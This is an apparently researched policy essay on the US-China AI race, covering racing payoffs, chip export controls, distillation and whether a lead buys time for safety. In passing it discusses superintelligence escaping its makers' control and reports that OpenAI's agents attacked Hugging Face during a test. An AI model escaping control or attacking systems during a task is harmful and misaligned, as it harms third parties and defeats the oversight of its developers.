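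America might also lose control of the AI it built, and a system that could defeat every army could defeat its makers. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. Such a leap would leave hardly any time to develop new methods of control.

Even an obedient superintelligence could end American democracy. Whoever gave it orders would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Courts and elections would then survive only if that person chose to respect them.

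Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They illustrate this with invented scores. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The two unequal scores are the wrong way round in the printed table, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 10*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even a weak inspection system might give each country enough confidence to hold back. But this threshold assumes that a country gains little by racing alone and winning. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. If racing alone scored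 more than 10, each country would race even if it fully trusted the other.

In another of their examples, America does race. It believes its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. America would be willing to stop only if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

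### Which assumption can a defender of racing give up?

A defender of racing could deny that China would go to war over a data centre. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) partly support this reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, although they too oppose racing. They warn that America could lose a race it had provoked, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the resulting AI. But they are less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and neither country would lightly bomb a nuclear power.

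*The Manhattan Trap* is probably weakest here, because a government can understand AI well enough to compete without being certain enough of its power to start a war. However, that uncertainty would disappear just as the danger became greatest. Rendall and colleagues point out that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

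Another reply is that a lead is useful but never decisive, as Prasad and Welch suggest with their naval comparison. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But anyone who gives this reply can't also claim that losing would mean permanent rule by Beijing. A temporary disadvantage might justify refusing to sell chips to China, but it's a poor reason to rush the most dangerous systems or override the Dutch government.

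Prasad and Welch also fear that China might attack Taiwan if it caught up with America and expected to fall behind again. One of their historical examples suggests that hindering China could create the same pressure to attack. Japan attacked America in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become increasingly dependent on American supplies, and Washington had cut off their oil that summer. If China expected a permanent chip shortage, it might also decide to fight rather than wait.

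Pimpale suggests that a country could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden leap, since cheaper satellites and interceptors could gradually undo deterrence. This would leave more time to solve problems of control. But rivals would see the satellites going up for years and could build more missiles, sabotage the project or attack it.

Amodei would slow American companies as well as deny China chips. That could reduce the risk of losing control, but it wouldn't do much about the other two dangers. China would still see America approaching unrivalled power, and Americans would still have to worry about who controlled that power.

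The case for racing also assumes that China would race whatever America did. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to America. Abiri cites a Chinese state report that Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications when he addressed the Politburo about AI in April 2025. Some of the other evidence is out of date. Rendall and colleagues mention the lack of nuclear-style technology controls and America's willingness to sell H200 chips, but Beijing proposed controls on its best models in October, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

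### A lasting American monopoly

People outside America have reason to fear an American monopoly too. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and says the administration is working towards American dominance. That comparison has different associations in China. Steamships helped Britain win the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and Chinese schools teach that a "century of humiliation" followed.

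Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the superiority they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. For many Russians, 1991 was the start of years of poverty, and by 1994 men's life expectancy had fallen by about six years. A Chinese citizen who dislikes the Communist Party could reasonably not want that for her country.

A Uyghur might welcome anything that weakened Beijing. But an American AI monopoly would free her only if Washington used it to make Beijing change, and that could mean a war fought partly where she lives. Other Chinese citizens might want a freer government without wanting a foreign one to be able to disarm it, since they can't vote in American elections either.

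America's allies have good reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. America has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. It was also the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs at first. But these institutions are accountable to Americans. Foreign customers had no vote on the order that cut them off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and the Dutch have had to oppose American bills that would control Dutch exports. America's allies would have much less to bargain with if it no longer needed their factories or soldiers.

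A monopoly could also endanger American democracy. Chan and colleagues warn that very powerful AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. If an American leader seized power, an ally that had accepted American supremacy because America was a democracy might find itself dependent on a dictatorship.

A Dutch or Japanese citizen could want America to stay somewhat ahead of China and still want neither country to be able to dominate the other. Her government has some leverage to insist on this, because American labs depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories. In return for joining America's export controls on China, allied governments could demand guaranteed access to American models and a say in how America uses them in war.

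## Does withholding chips and access slow the rival?

The danger of a Chinese lead may justify chip controls, but only if the controls have a realistic chance of preventing that lead. After four years of controls, Chinese models are still only about half a year behind American ones. Critics conclude that the controls have failed, while supporters credit them with keeping America ahead. The gap alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because nobody knows how large it would be without the controls.

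Suppose Chinese AI developers are six months behind American ones. If they would have been two months behind without export controls, the controls have added four months. If they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls have cost Nvidia money and wasted Chinese scientists' time without widening the gap. The gap might even have been eight months without controls, if the chip shortage drove Chinese engineers to invent cheaper methods that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. No one can observe how China would have done without the controls, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes what Chinese labs complain about, how much computing power they have, and what happens to them when they lose some of it.

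### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the leading model was last no better than that day's best open model. To allow for error, it resampled the test scores many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch applied a stricter standard, requiring the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

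The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. It put the model about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind.

Much of the difference comes from private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so DeepSeek's figures probably overstate its model's ability. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

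The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, whereas CAISI's figures show it widening. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, criticizes CAISI for giving models a very simple set-up for programming tasks instead of the tools that developers train them to use. This criticism also applies to Epoch.

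| Evaluator | Models compared | Subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Many | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five, including mathematics and cyber | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models | Mathematics, science, software and cyber | About 6 months |
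| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Only CAISI's two evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. The other three compare open models with closed ones, although the strongest open models are Chinese. The gap also changes abruptly whenever a lab releases a new model. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind American models. Two months later, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

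UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack on a company's network. In 2025 the institute had found gaps of six to ten months. Press coverage suggested a broader result, but the institute warned readers not to infer anything about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the later cyber figure, for GLM-5.3.

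The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, show how much the choice of test matters. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it went straight to the top of a popular programming leaderboard where users vote. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting web browser faults, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 on average, and K3 in none.

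Together these tests suggest a gap of four to eight months for most of 2026. It may be larger if American labs don't release their strongest models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but gives no calculation.

### Signs that the shortage hurts

In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He may have exaggerated to discourage further controls. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had less freedom to exaggerate when he spoke to investors in November 2025. He told them that Tencent would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips, and that its strategy had not changed.

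Analysts compare countries' total computing power by converting every chip into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The method leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it undervalues a chip such as the H20, which is slow but has a large memory.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that America would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be better. The gap in computing power is therefore larger than the gap in chip numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which it calls roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* puts China's share of the world's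 AI computing power at 10 percent. According to Epoch AI, five American companies together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Chinese labs would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. Aberdeen Investments reports that American technology giants have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese technology firms about $67 billion, though the Chinese figure may leave out a lot of spending by state-backed companies.

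Chinese developers would still have had many more chips than they do. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the 3.4 million H200-class chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have more than doubled China's computing power. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but even half that number would have made a big difference.

The most specific claims of delay concern the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with two Chinese labs. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but didn't. One person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or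 more if it loses all its rented computing power overseas, which computing power available in China couldn't replace. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Reuters published them a week after the rule took effect. The rule can't have caused most of GLM-5.5's delay so far, and one of the sources partly blamed American safeguards against distillation. But the forecasts suggest that Moonshot, at least, has no easy substitute for the chips it rents.

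### How the chips get through

Smugglers have supplied Chinese labs on a large scale. Epoch estimates the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to allow confidence in the median. Some of its evidence comes from trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Customs errors could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

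Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1 percent of Epoch's median estimate.

Huawei also got round the controls by using a Chinese company as a front to order from TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei through the front. RAND judged them equivalent to about a million H100s, far more than the number then thought to have been smuggled in.

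Renting chips through the cloud may matter more than either. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about a third to the computing power China owns, while the high figure would give Chinese labs more than five times what they own and make national totals almost meaningless. The range is this wide because cloud companies don't publish how much Chinese customers use, and apparently don't report it to the US government either.

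The past four years have been a poor test of whether withholding chips slows Chinese developers, because the United States mostly restricted which chips Chinese companies could own in China and left them fairly free to use the same chips elsewhere. Since November, Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a report in The Information cited by The Business Times, and has looked harder for chips to rent in Europe.

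### Who copied what?

Chinese labs can also keep up through distillation, which chip controls don't stop. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

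Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But a person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters also examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems.

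This makes it likely that Chinese labs distil American models, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to K3. A new architecture and copied answers could both have helped. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from. Or Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

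If distillation has helped Chinese labs stay close to American ones, a small gap doesn't prove that chips are unimportant. The Chinese labs might have fallen behind for lack of computing power and then partly caught up by learning from American models. For the same reason, a larger gap next year might be due to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against distillation rather than the export controls.

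### Does denial make China self-reliant?

Opponents argue that the controls do lasting harm to America's position by pushing China to learn to manage without the United States. They make separate claims about methods and about chips.

The claim about methods has some support. Because the H800's links are slow, DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own code to manage traffic between chips and used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run it. They probably would not have gone to so much trouble with unrestricted chips. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large.

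However, American labs also want to save money, and when DeepSeek publishes a method, they can use it on far more chips. The shortage may have changed which methods Chinese engineers worked on without making them better at finding new ones. The controls would have backfired only if the extra inventions were worth more to Chinese labs than the chips they went without, and Liang evidently didn't think they were.

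China's effort to make its own chips began long before the controls, so the controls can't have caused it. Beijing published a national plan for the semiconductor industry in 2014 and set up a large state investment fund the same year. Its "Made in China 2025" programme followed in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2018, four years before the American rules on AI chips.

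The restrictions may have sped China up by changing what Chinese companies buy. In 2024, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Since then, Chinese developers have had more reason to learn Huawei's system. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, says Huawei now reports more than 4 million developers on CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. It also says DeepSeek's engineers worked with Huawei before launching V4. Huawei's count of registered developers doesn't show how many do serious work on its chips. Still, a lab that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia.

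For now, though, Huawei has trouble making enough good chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the analysis behind Anthropic's forecast about Huawei, assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and a smaller share in each of the next two years, because Nvidia's output and the quality of its chips are growing faster. This comparison uses Nvidia's worldwide sales, so it overstates the gap between the two countries' labs. CFR attributes Huawei's trouble to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which have left its manufacturer, SMIC, with an older production process.

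Memory is another limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips, but as Qian points out, it can't make up for a lack of chips and memory.

The next Ascend chip, the 950DT, will do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. So the chip controls have probably sent customers to Huawei, and the equipment controls have kept it from supplying them all. This counts in favour of ITIF's proposal to sell China chips but not the machines that make them, at least as a way to delay a Chinese substitute. The chips America sold would still make Chinese labs faster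 in the meantime.

Beijing also caused part of the current shortage by not letting in the H200s stuck in Hong Kong. An American ban on those chips would have slowed nobody while Beijing was refusing them. China's leaders seem willing to let their labs fall behind for a few years so that Huawei can grow, which suggests they expect the controls to last.

### Training, serving and experiments

Labs use computing power to train models, to run them for users and to try out ideas. A shortage doesn't affect these equally.

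A large training run needs only a small share of a country's computing power. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 20,000 of them could do the training in a little over three months. Those chips would provide about 1 percent of the computing power China seems to own. But they have to be in one place with fast links between them, which is hard to arrange when chips are smuggled in small lots. CSIS therefore argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one dominant lab.

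Chinese labs haven't yet done so on that scale. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth as many as GPT-5. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch's index, 148 to 150. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, they would have halved in that time, so K2.5 would still have needed about six times fewer operations than ordinary progress predicts. Better methods, distillation or an error in Epoch's estimates could explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, a lab's lag isn't nearly proportional to its shortage of computing power.

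The computing power used to serve users is harder to reduce, because every question takes some. DeepSeek had to stop selling credit for its programming interface for nearly three weeks in February 2025, when R1 attracted more users than the company's servers could handle. In May 2025 Lau said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, but had a greater need for chips to run them.

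Anyone outside China can run an open-weight Chinese model on chips that its developer can't buy. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented H200s and Blackwell B200s. Withholding chips therefore does little to stop an American company from using DeepSeek's model. It does more to limit DeepSeek's own service, and so the income DeepSeek could spend on research.

A chip shortage probably hurts experiments most. A lab can't easily turn away paying customers or abandon a flagship model halfway through training, so its researchers get whatever computing power is left. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next models. Qian adds that the shortage makes Chinese labs less attractive to researchers in America, who would have less freedom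 to try new ideas and earn about an eighth as much.

Withholding chips could matter more as training changes. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then refine it through post-training, in which it practises tasks or learns from examples. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 percent to 7 percent. A lab with few chips could once put most of them into one big training run, but it has a harder time competing when progress depends on many rounds of practice and correction.

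VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who expects action against distillation to slow smaller updates first. He expects the limits on rented chips to have a major effect on the pretraining of flagship models.

### When denial should work best

Withholding chips could do little at first, because chips last for years and the early rules let Chinese companies keep buying the H800 and then the H20. It will also do less in the long run if Chinese chipmakers catch up within 10 to 15 years, as Amodei expects. It should work best in between, when American labs have replaced most of their chips with much faster ones and Huawei still can't make enough good substitutes. On CFR's figures, that period is now beginning, and it might last until about 2030.

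Even then, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says success depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. CSIS expects both to be extremely difficult, and thinks controls can at best slow China's efforts. The limits on renting will also take time to apply fully. VOA reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS could grant it.

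A wider gap at the end of 2027 wouldn't by itself show that denial had worked, because American labs might have sped up by using AI in their own research or blocked distillation more effectively. Comparing Chinese labs with one another would help separate these causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei. If the limits on renting matter, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose ground to DeepSeek after February. If all four fall behind America by the same amount, something else is probably responsible.

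The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai also seems to need rented chips. Switching to Huawei also has drawbacks. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

Supporters should also say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose that by the end of 2027 foreign data centres have stopped renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese labs, and smuggling has shrunk. If the best Chinese models are still only six to eight months behind on private tests, the labs will have lost much of their computing power without falling further behind, and the case for denial will have failed. If the gap is the same but the labs still have plenty of smuggled and rented chips, that would show poor enforcement, and tighter controls might still work. But supporters can't blame enforcement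 forever, because a policy that nobody can enforce has no realistic chance of success.

The case for withholding chips and access would be hurt most if a Chinese developer trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, without copying American models' answers, and it came within half a year of America's best. Chan calls performance on domestic chips "the real benchmark", and Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training runs. Washington will have little left to withhold if those systems prove reliable and Huawei can make enough of them.

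## Does a lead buy time for safety?

A longer American lead makes people safer only if American companies use it to train their next models later, or to move chips and staff from making AI stronger to making it safe. Whether they would do so depends partly on what they expect their closest competitor to do. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to work out this relationship mathematically in 2013.

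### How a rival affects the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

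Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks the other team's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ*. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

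- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, which is also what it can expect to get.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower such a reason, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if the fraction is greater than 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

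With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. The follower's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it holds back (0.25 × 0.2) or overtakes (0.25 − 0.2), so it gains nothing by cutting corners. But the leader has already cut so many corners that, if it wins, there is a 75 percent chance of disaster.

| What changes | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
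| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Hindering doubles the gap | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Reconciliation halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Hindering doubles the gap and raises enmity to 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Hindering adds a tenth to the gap and raises enmity to 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 76% |

Hindering a rival makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Controls that double the lead easily meet this condition, even if they cause a great deal of anger. Controls that the rival can evade may not, because they anger it about as much as effective controls would but slow it much less.

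Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but in this derivation the follower's enmity, meaning how badly it wants to stop the leader from winning, is what forces the leader to hurry. America's caution would therefore depend on how much Beijing fears an American victory. Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" probably increases that fear, while a believable promise to share the benefits would reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects.

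The formula also depends on the gap between the top two teams, whatever country they come from. In late 2026, a leading American company's closest competitor is another American company. Denying chips to DeepSeek doesn't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so in this model it wouldn't make either of them more careful. Chip restrictions could help only once something stopped the American companies from racing one another, such as the law that Amodei has asked Congress for.

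Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 38 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 59 percent if both teams know both. A leader that knows a competitor is close behind has an added reason to cut corners. This is a reason for caution about measuring the gap between America and China more accurately, though the researchers add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

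The model treats safety as something a team simply chooses, whereas real developers don't yet know how to make very powerful AI safe and need time to find out. It fixes each team's capability, so a follower can't learn from the leader. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and it excludes teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to the other side's success. Its percentages are therefore no guide to the real danger. The model is more useful as a warning that a policy can lengthen a lead and still lose some of the benefit by frightening the rival.

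### Spending six months

In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead with six months of it spent on safety. If Chinese labs kept going at the same pace, America would have 18 months of its lead left. If they slowed down half as much as the Americans did, they would lose three months and America would have 21 left.

The lead in late 2026 is much shorter. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk estimates that it is six to seven months, and would be 13 to 14 if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American ones. The table uses the upper figure of each range.

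| Lead at the start | After spending 6 months, if China keeps its pace | After spending 6 months, if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Amodei's example) | 18 | 21 |
| 14 months (no fast-following) | 8 | 11 |
| 7 months (now) | 1 | 4 |

A six-month slowdown, comfortable in Amodei's example, would use up nearly all of the present lead unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Most people in this debate assume they wouldn't. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that today's gap can't settle the matter, because some of China's ability is homegrown and some comes from America. The part that comes from America would grow more slowly if America slowed down.

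The ChinaTalk analysis tries to estimate how large that second part is. It calls fast-following "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese labs do this by distilling American models, but also by reading about methods that work, stealing secrets, and buying training data and practice tasks for far less than American labs paid a few months earlier.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, starts its estimate from computing power. It calculates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated how much of this lead Chinese labs recover through distillation. There is little evidence on this, but IFP calibrated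 its estimate against DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models and arrived at 6.5 months, or half. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI found by comparing the models themselves.

This agreement is encouraging, but the author's own adjustments weaken it. Epoch counts from the day a model is released, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the author adds two months to the lead, making it nine. If computing power accounts for a lead of 13 months, fast-following has narrowed the gap by only four. Yet the author thinks IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is too low, because it covers only distillation. Adding a larger figure to nine gives a lead of more than 15 months without fast-following, which computing power can't fully explain. Better American researchers might explain the rest, or one of the estimates might be wrong by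 a few months, which would matter when the measured lead is only about seven.

If fast-following wins back half of whatever lead America would otherwise have, each month America slows down shortens its actual lead by only half a month. For example, if the lead would be 14 months without fast-following, Chinese labs recover seven and America is seven months ahead. If America then waits for six months, the underlying lead falls to eight months, Chinese labs recover four, and America is four months ahead, as in the last column of the table. This is a simplification, because Chinese labs could spend the wait extracting more from the American models they already have.

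### Two ways to slow down

The ChinaTalk author considers two policies. Under the first, the government limits what companies may use to build stronger models, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. The author expects America to lose a significant part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of computing power sets companies back less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, as IFP's figures suggest, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months.

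Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* by comparing computing power. He thinks America's few months' lead over China in research matters less than having nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This suggests that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, an American lab that halved its research computing power would still work about a third faster than the Chinese one, and could use the other half for safety and security.

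Parrack considers two developments that would shrink the advantage his argument depends on: China could pool its chips in one project while American companies went on competing, or export controls could fail. Like Amodei, he thinks chip controls make it feasible for America to slow down. But he thinks it is already feasible, so someone who accepts his argument has less reason to demand a longer lead first.

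Under the second policy in the ChinaTalk analysis, companies keep building just as fast but test each model for longer before releasing it. The author thinks this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. If American labs held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. American companies would lose some income, though their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese labs.

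Longer testing would protect the public from a model that helps people write computer viruses or make weapons. It would do much less about dangers that arise inside the companies before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about release dates wouldn't have stopped them. It also wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. The author accepts that this second policy isn't really a slowdown. It requires little sacrifice partly because it doesn't restrict the most dangerous work.

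Both forecasts assume that Chinese labs will keep learning from American models, which American companies are trying hard to prevent. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its new safeguards cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its programming ability poorly, because customers still see every file the model edits and every command it runs, and can check the result by running the code. Chinese labs seem to have copied programming more than anything else. Of the 16 million suspicious exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax that focused on programming.

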